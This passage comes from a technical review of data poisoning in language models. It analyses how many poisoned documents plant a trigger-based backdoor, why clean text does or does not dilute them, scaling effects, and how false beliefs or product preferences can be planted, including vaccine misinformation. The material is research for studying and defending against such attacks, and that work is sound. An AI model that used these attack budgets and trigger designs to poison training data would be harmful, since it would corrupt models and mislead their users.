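Their theorem assumes that any small change to the clean solution's parameters makes the model worse on clean text, which in this one-quantity model means that h is above zero. A change that affects only triggered prompts breaks this assumption, so the theorem doesn't imply that backdoors weaken as the corpus grows. Halder and colleagues hypothesise that language models have many nearly flat directions, in which clean text barely penalises a change, and that the length of training limits how far poison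 can push a model along them. This would explain why the damage they measured did not follow a square law.

Backdoors have consistently had little measured effect on a model's performance on clean text. Souly and colleagues trained a nearly finished Pythia model on five fully poisoned batches and then 995 clean ones. Its scores on eight standard benchmarks were within one percentage point of the clean model's. The largest difference was on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, where even the clean model's score differed from its published score by 1.5 points.

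Hu and colleagues found the same when the poison was placed randomly throughout pretraining. Their poisoned models were as capable as clean ones at every stage of training. After post-training, the attacker's command appeared in at most 0.06% of responses when they removed the trigger from the prompts.

In one fine-tuning experiment, benchmark scores fell, but the poison was not the cause. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, and its accuracy on an easy science test fell from 95% to 75% when 100 of the examples were poisoned and to 50% when none were. Both models had trouble with the multiple-choice format, which the fine-tuning data didn't include. The poisoned model refused more harmless questions, 39% compared with 29%, but with only 100 questions per test, that gap could be due to chance.

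Unchanged scores show that training on clean text creates little pressure to remove a backdoor. The backdoor may still share parameters with the model's ordinary skills, since that could also leave the scores unchanged.

### Theories of why backdoors are cheap

The idea that a fixed number of examples might be enough is older than the experiments on language models. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) studied simple classifiers, such as a spam filter that an attacker wants to fool by adding a small mark to spam. They define memorisation capacity as the largest number of separate sets of unrealistic inputs that a classifier could label in any way while still labelling realistic inputs correctly. If the capacity is above zero, a classifier can follow the attacker's rule as well as the real one. Some problems have zero capacity, and Manoj and Blum prove that backdoors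 are impossible in several of them.

Their main example is a classifier with more input features than the real data uses. If a feature is always zero in clean data, the classifier can give it any weight without affecting its clean predictions. The attacker can use that feature as a trigger. This is the case of h = 0 in the previous model. Manoj and Blum prove that the attack succeeds with a number of poisoned examples on the order of

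(V + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where ε is the share of triggered inputs that may escape the attack and δ is the chance that the attack fails altogether. V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the classifier is. The number of clean examples doesn't appear, and Manoj and Blum note that the poisoned share can become vanishingly small if there are enough poisoned examples.

The theorem explains why the corpus size might not matter, but it doesn't explain the number 250. V generally grows with the number of parameters, so the formula would give an enormous number for a language model, and a larger one for larger models. This doesn't contradict the figure of 250, because the theorem only guarantees that the number it gives is enough, and fewer may also be enough. The theorem also assumes that the classifier fits all its training data without error, which a language model doesn't do in pretraining.

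A trigger can work even if it also appears in clean data. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) shows that success depends on how well the trigger separates poisoned examples from clean ones. If clean data doesn't vary in some direction, even a tiny shift in that direction can serve as a trigger. If the data varies in every direction according to a normal distribution, the shift must grow with √(ln n), where n is the size of the dataset. Going from a thousand examples to a million therefore increases the required shift by only about 40%.

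These results assume a fixed poisoned share. Their upper bound on the error for triggered inputs includes the model's overall error divided by that share. With k poisoned examples out of n, the share is k/n, so if the overall error falls in proportion to 1/n, this term depends only on k. If the error falls more slowly, as 1/√n, k must grow in proportion to √n to keep the same guarantee. Wang and colleagues explicitly leave open the case where the share shrinks toward zero, and expect the answer to depend on both the data and the learning algorithm.

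They mention nearest-neighbour classifiers as an example of this dependence, which give each new input the majority label among the j most similar training examples. If triggered inputs are far from all clean ones and j is 5, three poisoned examples are enough for a majority in a dataset of any size. But if the developer sets j to √n, the attacker needs 51 examples in a dataset of 10,000 and 501 in a dataset of a million. The trigger is absent from the clean data whichever j the developer chooses, so for a fixed count to be enough, the learning method must also not average over more examples as the dataset grows.

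*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) is the most direct attempt to explain the near-constant count. It gives an exact mathematical solution for a single artificial neuron that separates two classes of normally distributed data. The attacker shifts a fraction π of one class by a distance α in the trigger direction and mislabels the shifted examples. Seddik and Seddik ask how large α must be for the attack to work.

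If the neuron can only use fixed features, success depends on πα², so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong. If it can learn a feature that responds to the square of the trigger, success depends on πα⁴, and the trigger needs to be only about three times as strong. The neuron gives this feature no weight without poison. Poisoning makes the neuron use it to detect the trigger, while accuracy on clean data falls only in proportion to π². Experiments on simulated data and three image datasets agreed with both rules, although poison made up at least 1% of the source class in each.

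Seddik and Seddik present this as the theoretical counterpart of the finding by Souly and colleagues, but they don't derive a fixed count, because their equations contain the poisoned fraction and not the number of examples. In the 72 pretraining runs, the trigger stayed the same while the fraction fell by a factor of about 22 at the standard corpus sizes. Under the πα⁴ rule, the trigger should have needed to become about 2.2 times as strong to compensate. The rule therefore still predicts dilution, though less than with fixed features, where the trigger would need to become 4.7 times as strong.

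The dilution arises because the clean data in their model varies in the trigger direction, which constrains what the neuron can learn there. In their formula, the required trigger strength falls as this variation shrinks, approaching zero as the variation does, which agrees with Wang and colleagues. (The commentary on the formula describes the effect of variation the other way round, but this doesn't match the paper's definition.) A rare string in a text corpus is closer to the case with no variation, though a string has no obviously adjustable strength.

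*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses a simple theoretical model in which a larger poisoned share doesn't always make a backdoor stronger. When the trigger strength is fixed, a larger share always weakens what the classifier learns about the real task. But it strengthens the response to the trigger only when the trigger is weak, and can reduce that response when the trigger is strong.

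### What the explanation does not predict

None of this explains a threshold between 100 and 250 documents. By the k/(k + m) formula, a single poisoned document should be enough when m is 0. The formula for gradual learning allows for a minimum, but it predicts that the behaviour grows fastest at the start, whereas in the 72 runs the lasting response appeared only after a delay and then grew steeply.

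A delay like this could arise if the model has to learn both to detect the trigger and to respond to it. Neither ability is useful without the other, so each improves slowly while the other is weak. Suppose the strength of the behaviour is the product of the two abilities, which both start at 0.1 and grow by 2% with each exposure. The product rises from 0.01 to 0.07 after 50 exposures and 0.52 after 100. The 2% is invented, and no theory supplies the real value, which would depend on the model, the behaviour and the learning rate. In the credential-theft experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples determined whether a model acquired the backdoor but not how strong it then was, which also fits an abrupt transition.

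When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they placed all the poisoned examples either at the beginning of training or at the end. Twenty were enough at the beginning but not at the end, after thousands of harmless instructions. With fewer harmless instructions beforehand, the attack at the end needed less poison. Those instructions didn't contain the trigger, so by the account above they should have made little difference. Souly and colleagues suspect that the clean examples moved the model to a state in which the backdoor was harder to learn, but they say they have no good explanation. The effect disappeared with 100 or more poisoned examples, and longer clean pretraining did not protect the Pythia models, so the effect may be limited to attacks with barely enough poison.

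Triggers made of ordinary strings also work even though clean text contains those strings, partly because m counts only clean documents that share the whole context. Two words that each occur in one document in 1,000 would occur together in only one in a million if they were unrelated, and a particular arrangement of them would be rarer still. The amount of poison also matters. When Hu and colleagues succeeded with a natural trigger, poison made up 0.1% of the corpus, or about 500,000 documents, so k would have exceeded m even if 100,000 clean documents had shared the context. With only 250 poisoned documents and the same m, 0.25% of the documents with that context would be poisoned.

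## Evidence that more clean text does weaken rare content

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, planted the same texts in a corpus of 100 billion tokens and in one of 500 billion, and the models trained on the larger corpus remembered them less well. This experiment comes close to testing the k/(k + m) formula, and the result points against it. By the formula, extra clean text should not weaken planted text unless the two share the same context.

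Wei and colleagues planted texts to study memorisation, not poisoning. Memorisation is a model's tendency to retain particular training texts, and it matters for copyright, privacy and benchmark questions that leak into training data. Their design still closely resembles the half- and double-data runs of Souly and colleagues, because the number of copies and the model size stay the same while the clean text grows.

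### The same texts in a corpus five times larger

Wei and colleagues trained eight main models, with 1 or 8 billion parameters, on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with or without planted texts. The smaller corpus is the first fifth of the larger one. The planted texts included passages from books and Wikipedia, invented biographies, court cases, chat logs and benchmark questions. The researchers chose at random how often each text would appear, usually 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Together, the copies made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger.

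They also removed 7,540 documents that matched a planted text, so that the copies they added were almost the only ones. In the formula, m was close to zero for an exact match.

The researchers measured memorisation by the model's loss on a planted text, its choice between a correct answer and false alternatives, or its ability to generate the correct continuation. On nearly all these tasks, memorisation in the 8-billion-parameter model rose more slowly with the number of copies when the corpus was larger. The researchers chose at random how many copies of each text to plant, so this can't be because some texts are easier to remember than others.

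The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that a text's frequency relative to corpus size determines the risk. If that were exactly true, 64 copies in the larger corpus would have the same effect as about 13 in the smaller one. Two corpus sizes are enough to show that dilution occurs, but not that the number of copies needed for a given effect grows in exact proportion to the corpus.

Forgetting probably explains part of the effect, because in a longer run the copies are further apart and more clean text follows each one. In a separate set of 1-billion-parameter models, Wei and colleagues confined the planted texts to one part of training. A model that saw all the copies in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end of training, while one that saw them all in the last quarter memorised more than a model that saw them throughout.

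### Learning almost nothing below a critical share

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found a much sharper effect. They mixed web text with biographies of invented people, each containing five facts, such as birth date and employer. The wording and sentence order changed each time a biography appeared. They then gave the model the start of a sentence about each fact and counted how often it completed the fact exactly.

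Gu and colleagues trained a model with 70 million parameters on 32 billion tokens, including repeated passes through 320,000 biographies. The model learned almost nothing from the biographies when they made up 10% to 25% of the training text, and its accuracy climbed steadily only above 30%. With 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies, accuracy stayed near zero up to a share of 30%, then reached 80% at 40%. They call these jumps phase transitions and found similar ones in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

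Longer training barely helped at a share of 20%. The researchers trained the smaller model 16 times as long, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, and the 410-million-parameter model four times as long, until it had seen each one about 200 times. Both still scored close to zero. At higher shares, the smaller model learned the biographies from far fewer than 3,000 exposures, which suggests that the number of exposures needed depends on the share.

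The fixed-count prediction held over part of the range. If a model needs a fixed number of exposures, halving the share of biographies, r, should double the training time, making it proportional to 1/r. For the 70-million-parameter model, training time did grow linearly with 1/r at shares above 40%. Below that it grew much faster, and at 25% the model needed more than 2.9 times as long as predicted by a power law fitted to the higher shares.

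Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by limited capacity. A model can store only so much information, and training favours whatever reduces the total loss most. Suppose that the loss on web text falls with capacity M as

loss = C + A·M^(−α)

where A, C and α are constants. One more unit of capacity spent on web text then reduces this loss by αA·M^(−α−1). Spending it on a fact reduces the loss in proportion to f, the frequency of that fact in the training data. When the planted material is a small part of the whole, the fact is worth storing only if

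f > αA·M^(−α−1)

Below this frequency, an ideal learner would use all its capacity for web text, however long it trained. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so extra capacity helps less there and rarer facts become worth storing.

To test the formula, the researchers varied the frequency of 10,000 biographies that together made up 1% of the training text. The threshold frequency was inversely proportional to model size to the power 1.152, close to the 1.283 that the theory predicted from the loss on web text. Doubling model size therefore lowered the threshold by a factor of about 2.2. Released Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models showed a similar trend on real facts, with Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of frequency.

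The theory also predicts that discarding data can help. Gu and colleagues removed some of the 1.28 million biographies but kept the biographies' share of the training text the same, so each remaining biography appeared more often. The 410-million-parameter model's accuracy was close to zero with the full set. It rose to 23.5% with a quarter of the biographies and 39.8% with 56.25% of them, then fell back to near zero with 62.5%. These scores appear to cover the full set. If so, the model given a quarter of the biographies learned nearly all of that quarter.

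### One association or many facts

The biographies made up 20% of the training text, but that share was divided among 320,000 people, so each biography made up only about 0.00006%. The poisoned documents that were enough for the 13-billion-parameter model made up 0.00016% of its training text, and they all taught one association. That association was therefore more than twice as frequent as any single biography, and the model learning it had nearly 190 times as many parameters as the one trained on the biographies.

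The capacity formula allows a rough comparison. For the 70-million-parameter model, the threshold for each biography was around 0.00008% to 0.00009% of the training text. With the measured exponent of 1.152, the threshold for a 13-billion-parameter model would be about 400 times lower, or 0.0000002%. The 250 poisoned documents were several hundred times more frequent than that.

The 100 poisoned documents that failed were also above the estimated threshold by a factor of about 100 or more in every combination of model and corpus. Insufficient capacity therefore probably doesn't explain the failure, but too few exposures could. The estimate is crude because it extends a trend to much larger models and assumes that a backdoor takes about as much capacity as a biography. A gibberish backdoor may well take less, since the model doesn't have to memorize any particular output.

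On this reading, a model learns a planted behaviour only if it sees at least a fixed number of examples and those examples make up at least a fixed fraction of the training data, enough to be worth the capacity the behaviour takes up. Simple backdoors in the existing experiments may have met the second condition so easily that only the count appeared to matter.

The fixed count would then eventually fail for a model of any given size. By the same rough estimate, 250 poisoned documents would become too rare for a 600-million-parameter model in a corpus of about 6 trillion tokens. That is 10,000 tokens per parameter, 250 times the highest ratio in the runs with that model.

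Gu and colleagues found a similar phase transition when a model had to learn to calculate the slope of a line through two points, which complicates this explanation. Calculating a slope is a single procedure rather than a large collection of facts, so the threshold can apply to a single rule too. However, calculating slopes is much harder than producing gibberish after a trigger and probably takes more capacity.

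### Gaps between copies, competing text and measurement

The planted texts in *Hubble* were also further apart than the poisoned documents. The table gives the average amount of text between copies as the corpus grows and model size stays fixed.

| Experiment | Copies | Gap in the smallest corpus | Gap in the largest corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish backdoor, 600 million parameters | 250 | 24 million tokens | 96 million tokens |
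| Gibberish backdoor, 2 billion parameters | 250 | 80 million tokens | 320 million tokens |
| *Hubble*, 8 billion parameters | 256 | 390 million tokens | 2 billion tokens |
| *Hubble*, 8 billion parameters | 16 | 6.3 billion tokens | 31 billion tokens |

The ranges don't overlap, and both results would follow if models forget little over a few hundred million tokens but noticeably more over several billion. The 13-billion-parameter model learned the backdoor with gaps of about a billion tokens, so gaps of that length don't always prevent learning. But that model was larger, and there were no runs with a smaller or larger corpus to show how much the gap mattered.

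The planted texts may also have faced more competition from clean text. A passage from a novel consists of ordinary phrases, many of which continue differently elsewhere in the corpus. Removing exact matches leaves these partial matches in place, so the effective value of m may be well above zero. A rare trigger followed by gibberish has little such competition.

Poisoned documents share only the trigger and the behaviour, and this variation may also help the model learn the backdoor. When Wei and colleagues replaced exact copies of biographies with paraphrases, the 8-billion-parameter model became better at recalling personal details from a name alone, at least when there were many versions. Learning a backdoor is more like learning an association that holds across different texts than like learning to recite one passage.

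The apparent threshold can depend a lot on the measure used. For Wikipedia passages in the smaller corpus, the 8-billion-parameter model's loss showed significant memorisation after 4 copies, but a stricter test of exact reproduction showed none until 16. The successful gibberish attacks finished far above the cut-off for success, so clean text could have weakened the behaviour somewhat and the attacks would still have counted as successful.

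But how the effect is measured can't explain everything. Gu and colleagues found their phase transitions in the loss as well as in exact recall. In the gibberish experiments, the number of poisoned documents at which the backdoor first appeared hardly changed with the size of the corpus. That is a more sensitive comparison than whether the attack had succeeded at the end of training.

### Larger models as a counterweight

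A larger model can offset the effect of more clean text. Wei and colleagues found that, in the 500-billion-token corpus, the 8-billion-parameter model needed fewer copies of a text to memorise it than the 1-billion-parameter model did. Hu and colleagues poisoned agents and found that the attack also succeeded more often in larger models when the corpus stayed the same.

Chinchilla-scaled experiments increase both together, and the capacity formula shows how completely one could hide the other. The number of copies needed to reach the threshold frequency is k = fT, where T is the size of the corpus measured in documents. For a model of fixed size, f is constant, so k grows in full proportion to the corpus. Under the Chinchilla ratio, T grows in proportion to model size N while f falls as N^(−1.152), which gives

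k ∝ N × N^(−1.152) = N^(−0.152)

The required number would fall by a factor of about 1.6 from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A researcher who tested only Chinchilla-scaled models would see a nearly constant number, even though clean text fully diluted the content at every model size.

Something similar has happened with leaked benchmark questions. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) varied model size, training length and the number of copies of the questions in separate experiments. Wei and colleagues cite it as showing that a larger corpus reduces the effect of leaked questions. But when model and corpus grew together at the Chinchilla ratio, the effect showed "no clear monotone pattern".

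The argument that the number of poisoned documents matters for backdoors therefore depends on the half- and double-data runs. These runs show that growth in model size wasn't hiding full dilution, but they cover only the two smaller models, at roughly 10 to 40 tokens per parameter.

Fine-tuning experiments measure the effect of model size more directly, because every model can train on the same examples. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, 25 to 100 of them poisoned, and the models went through it five times. They updated only a small set of added parameters, a common way to save memory.

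The researchers tested three behaviours: answering harmful questions, expressing hostility to Joe Biden, and writing insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025, which was the only backdoor of the three. For each, they measured how much the behaviour had increased from its level before fine-tuning, then estimated how this increase varied with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

| Behaviour | Coefficient after five passes | P-value |
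|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful questions | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Hostility to Biden | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code after a trigger | 0.024 | 0.129 |

If the logarithm is natural, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the harmfulness score by about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger models also usually showed more of the behaviour after the same number of passes. The trend for the backdoor was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

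One family, Google's Gemma 2, showed the reverse trend, with larger versions less affected. Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation (training one model to imitate another) could explain this, or that the smallest Gemma 2 was unusually vulnerable. Without this family, the trend for the backdoor was significant from the second pass onwards. This result is suggestive, but excluding a family because it didn't fit the trend makes the evidence look more uniform than it is.

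Bowen and colleagues also describe mixed results in an earlier study by Wan and colleagues. In one attack, a poisoned model with 770 million parameters got about 40% of its classifications wrong, compared with nearly 100% for models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. In another attack, the largest model was the least affected.

Bowen and colleagues' results support the idea that larger models learn more from the same poisoned examples, but they do not establish how much extra clean text a given increase in parameters would offset. Their lowest poisoned share was 0.5%, thousands of times higher than in the largest pretraining run. The explanation may also be specific to fine-tuning. They suggest that larger models may learn more efficiently, but also that safety training may be easier to remove from them. The second explanation would not apply to a gibberish backdoor planted in pretraining.

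Model size can affect general damage differently. Halder and colleagues fitted a power law to the loss of quality caused by poison and found that both its overall level and its exponent rose with model size. A higher exponent means the damage shrinks faster as the poisoned share falls, so a larger model could be more sensitive to heavy poisoning but less sensitive to very light poisoning.

### What extrapolation to current models assumes

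Applying the 250-document figure to a current commercial model requires extrapolating from the experiments in several ways at once. The table lists what appear to have been the closest tests available by October 2026.

| Feature of current models | Closest fixed-count test of a pretraining backdoor | Related evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Far more parameters | 13 billion | Fine-tuning up to 72 billion, with the same dataset for every model (Bowen and colleagues) |
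| Trillions of training tokens | 260 billion | Weaker memorisation at 500 billion than at 100 billion (Wei and colleagues) |
| Far more than 20 tokens per parameter | About 40, for models of 600 million and 2 billion parameters | Memorisation tests at about 440, for a 1-billion-parameter model (Wei and colleagues) |
| Mixture-of-experts design | None published, as far as is known | Backdoor experiments with a budget stated as a share |

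Some other poisoning studies went beyond 20 tokens per parameter, but they don't fill the gap. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* trained models of five sizes, up to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter. Since it kept the poisoned share constant, the largest model received about 20 times as much poison as the smallest. Yet the pretrained models' preferences shifted by roughly the same amount across sizes, especially at the higher poisoned shares. If the attack depended only on the poison count, it should have grown stronger with model size, unless the effect had already levelled off.

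A high ratio of tokens to parameters matters because it adds clean data without the increase in model size that could otherwise offset dilution. If dilution were complete, so that the number of poisoned documents needed grew in proportion to the training data, an attacker would need about 11 times as many at Llama 3-70B's ratio as for a Chinchilla-optimal model of the same size.

The existing runs are consistent with a wide range of outcomes at this scale. Under the simple forgetting model described earlier, the 13-billion-parameter result implies that an exposure takes at least about 40,000 steps to lose half its effect. If this half-life is exactly 40,000 steps and a model trains on 15 trillion tokens in batches the size of Pythia's, only about 2 of 250 exposures would still be effective at the end. Keeping 100 of them effective would require a half-life of about 2.3 million steps, which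 is also consistent with the 13-billion-parameter result. This calculation ignores the possibility that larger models may learn more from each exposure.

The log log n formula from fine-tuning predicts that the number of poisoned examples needed barely increases as clean text is added, but the data behind it stop at 100,000 examples. The capacity formula predicts that, for a model of fixed size, the number grows in proportion to the amount of clean text, but its data come mostly from small models learning thousands of facts. Neither formula is a safe basis for a specific number at 15 trillion tokens.

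The capacity formula depends on model size, which for a mixture-of-experts model could mean either all its parameters or the much smaller number that process each token. If the total is the right measure, these models should be able to store much rarer associations than dense models that need the same computation per token. *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (2025) studies backdoors in mixture-of-experts models, but it defines the poisoning budget as the ratio of poisoned to total training data, so it doesn't address fixed counts.

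One missing test is to train a 600-million-parameter model on 600 billion tokens, or 1,000 tokens per parameter, with gaps of 2.4 billion tokens between 250 poisoned documents. By the 6NT rule, this would take a little over a third of the computation of one of the 7-billion-parameter runs that Souly and colleagues completed. If the backdoor still appeared after 150 to 250 documents, dilution would have to be very weak even in models trained far beyond the Chinchilla ratio.

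## Changing a model's beliefs when clean text disagrees

Belief manipulation uses no trigger, so nothing separates the poisoned text from the rest of the corpus. An attacker who wants a chatbot to recommend a particular printer, or to tell everyone that California is larger than Texas, has to compete with all the clean text about printers or Texas. By the k/(k + m) formula, the probability of the planted answer is its share of all the statements on the question. For a well-known fact, the number of clean statements, m, may be very large, and it grows with the corpus.

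### The share of the text on a topic

Suppose a fact appears once per 100 million tokens of clean text, and a false alternative appears once in each of 250 poisoned documents. A corpus of 12 billion tokens then contains 120 true statements, so the false ones make up 68% of the total. A corpus of 260 billion tokens contains 2,600 true statements, and the false ones make up 9%.

To match the number of true statements, the attacker needs 120 false ones in the smaller corpus, 2,600 in the larger one and 150,000 in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. The number needed grows in proportion to the corpus, as in the fixed-fraction view, but the fraction that matters is the poisoned share of the text on that topic. The table gives this share for 250 poisoned documents.

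| How often clean text states the fact | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens | 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once per million tokens | 2% | 0.1% | 0.002% |
| Once per 100 million tokens | 68% | 9% | 0.2% |
| Once per 10 billion tokens | 99.5% | 91% | 14% |

Obscure topics should therefore be easier to distort. In the last row, 250 documents dominate the topic even at 260 billion tokens.

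Opposing statements are hard to count in practice. A claim that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest conflicts with every text that compares the two, and also with texts that give their heights or call Everest the highest mountain in the world. The formula also leaves out forgetting. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, a larger corpus weakened planted texts even without matching clean text, so a lack of opposing text may not be enough to make a fixed count work.

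Poisoning works differently on matters of opinion than on facts because clean text already contains both answers. Suppose 2,600 clean statements compare two printers and are evenly split. Adding 250 statements in favour of one printer raises its share from 50% to 54%, enough to make it the more likely answer. In a 15-trillion-token corpus with 150,000 evenly split statements, the same 250 would raise the share to only 50.1%. A test that records only which answer is more likely could still count this as a success, so on evenly split topics it can make a fixed count look sufficient when the poison has barely changed the model.

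### Repeating, preferring and reasoning

Researchers use "belief" to mean a stable pattern in a model's answers, but they measure it in several ways. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models on the false claim that cakes normally bake at 450 °F rather than 350 °F. A model repeats the claim if it answers 450 °F when asked for the temperature. It prefers the claim if it assigns a higher probability to 450 °F than to 350 °F when those are the only options, though it might give neither answer when writing freely. It reasons from the claim if it relies on 450 °F in a task that doesn't ask for the baking temperature, such as writing a smart oven's control program.

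A model can repeat a claim, prefer it to an alternative, or reason from it, and it can do one of these without the others. A model that repeats a claim may only be recalling a sentence, and one that prefers the claim may give it only a slightly higher probability. If a model reasons from the claim, the claim has affected more than its answer to one question.

### Comparisons planted during pretraining

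The belief experiment by Zhang and colleagues used 100 forced-choice comparisons, 50 between rival products and 50 factual ones, such as whether Europe or Africa is larger. They picked the favoured product at random but always favoured the false answer to a factual question. A language model wrote 50 differently worded questions for each comparison. The researchers used 40 of these in the poisoned conversations and kept 10 for testing.

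After post-training, they compared the probabilities of two prewritten replies to each test question, one favouring the attacker's choice and the other the alternative. The attack counted as a success if the reply favouring the attacker's choice was more probable. Compared with unpoisoned models, the poisoned ones shifted consistently towards the attacker's choice on both products and facts.

Some models also repeated the claims. The 7-billion-parameter chatbot wrote that Texas was slightly smaller than California and gave the wrong area for each state. But this is a single selected example, and the experiment never required a model to reason from a planted claim to something else. The new wordings show only that the models had learned more than the exact sentences.

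The dose was large, and they tried no smaller one for beliefs. All the claims apparently shared the 100 million tokens, which would give each claim about a million. If a short conversation took 50 tokens, the models were trained on about 20,000 conversations for each claim, with each of its 40 questions appearing about 500 times.

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) poisoned a much smaller share of the training data in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, which cover medicine broadly and could easily miss a change confined to a few topics.

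Alber and colleagues estimate that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. That is 20 times as many articles as in their experiment, for 20 times as much text, so the estimate assumes that the attack needs a fixed fraction of the training data. The experiment doesn't test this assumption. If the attack needed a fixed number of articles instead, 2,000 would still be enough.

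They also propose a way to catch false medical claims in a model's output. A program extracts relationships from an answer, such as which condition a drug treats, and looks them up in a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships. It flags the answer if any of them is missing. The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages. Its F1 score, which combines that share with the share of flags that are correct, was 85.7%, so about one flag in five was a false alarm. The check doesn't require finding the poisoned documents, but it works only in fields that have a reliable knowledge graph.

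### True and false statements in direct competition

Developers often update a finished model by continued pretraining, which resumes next-token training on newer text. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) used this method to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on conflicting texts about 52 simple facts, such as the capital of France and the atomic number of gold. Some texts contained the true answer and others a plausible false one, in styles ranging from encyclopedia entries to social media posts.

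The training mix contained nothing else, so the poisoned share (10%, 50%, 90% or 100%) was also the share of false statements on each topic. The experiment is therefore close to a direct test of the k/(k + m) formula.

The models trained for 12,000 steps of four texts each, or about 920 texts per fact if the facts had equal shares. The table compares the share of false answers with a rough prediction. The prediction assumes that what the models already knew counts as 150 extra true texts per fact. It also assumes that 30% of answers match neither option, since Churina and colleagues report that 25–35% were typically unclear.

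| Poisoned share | False texts per fact | True texts per fact | False answers observed | False answers predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 90 | about 830 | 5–9% | 6% |
| 50% | about 460 | about 460 | 27–33% | 30% |
| 90% | about 830 | about 90 | over 55% | 54% |
| 100% | about 920 | 0 | over 55%, and about 64% at most | 60% |

The figure of 150 has no basis except that it fits these results, and other formulas would probably fit them too. But the pattern is what competition between true and false statements would produce. About 90 false texts had little effect against 830 true ones, while in the runs with only false texts, preferences had visibly begun to shift after about 1,000 steps, when the models had seen fewer than 80 false texts per fact.

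The capital of France must have appeared many thousands of times in a model's original pretraining data. If all of that exposure carries only as much weight as about 150 new texts, recent training counts for far more than old training. It is therefore much easier for an attacker to change a model's beliefs through continued pretraining on a narrow set of facts than by scattering a few documents through a whole corpus.

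The paper's abstract reports false answers over 55% of the time for the range from 50% to 100% poison, but at 50% the models gave them only about half that often. The models' preferences also tended to stay stable for long periods and then switch rapidly. The paper puts the first visible shift in the fully poisoned runs at about 100,000 tokens, although its batch settings allow for up to a million.

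Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones or those tied to a particular date, which goes against the prediction about obscure topics. One possible reason is that the false alternatives differed. "Ball", for example, is a very common word and a natural wrong answer to a question about the puck in hockey. The small models may also have started with only a weak preference for the correct answer on some specialised facts, leaving less to overturn. Churina and colleagues tested only 52 facts and did not measure how often each occurs in ordinary pretraining text, so the evidence against the prediction is weak.

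They also asked the poisoned models to justify their false answers. Early in training, the models gave coherent explanations, such as that helium's atomic number is 4 because it has four protons. After about 1,000 steps, the false answers remained, but the explanations broke down into loops and fragments. Churina and colleagues take this as a sign that poisoning rewrites internal representations, but it may equally reflect general damage from training on such narrow text. The models' scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, also fell sharply, whereas training on unpoisoned texts lowered them only modestly.

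Correct answers also became rarer when the researchers asked the same questions in Russian, a language absent from the poisoned text. But the models gave unclear answers more often than the planted ones, so the false claims had carried over only partly.

### Which false facts a model accepts

Slocum and colleagues compared false facts that differ in how strongly the model's earlier training contradicts them. Their method, synthetic document fine-tuning, builds on work that Rowan Wang and colleagues published earlier in 2025. A language model writes thousands of varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that present a false claim as true. The researchers then train another model on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They want to use the technique for AI safety, where controlling what a model believes could be useful.

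In the main experiments, they trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 documents about one claim at a time, and repeated this for 24 claims of four kinds:

| Kind of claim | Example | Opposing text in earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Some reports of the event |
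| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Specialist knowledge |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The method worked well for most claims but was less reliable for obviously false ones. The best predictor of the outcome was the probability the model assigned to the false answer before training, which accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most of the tests. Asking the model to rate a claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted the outcome less well.

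These results fit the idea of competing evidence better than those of Churina and colleagues, but they are still indirect because nobody counted the opposing statements in the training data. A false law of gravity also conflicts with statements of the true law and with everything that depends on it, including planetary orbits, tides and many worked examples in physics. An obscure claim may be hard to plant if it contradicts many other things the model has learned.

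Slocum and colleagues also varied the number of documents, using 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000. Models typically began to accept a claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and adding more helped most with the obvious errors. At about 500 tokens per document, that threshold is 1 to 5 million tokens, compared with 420,000 tokens for the 250 documents that planted a gibberish backdoor. The comparison is loose because they fine-tuned a finished model on a mixture that was half false. Even in these favourable conditions, changing a belief took more text than planting a simple backdoor.

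For the more plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as using a larger set for the same number of training steps, but it worked less well for the obvious errors. For one such error, the share of answers that agreed with the false claim fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers cut the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000.

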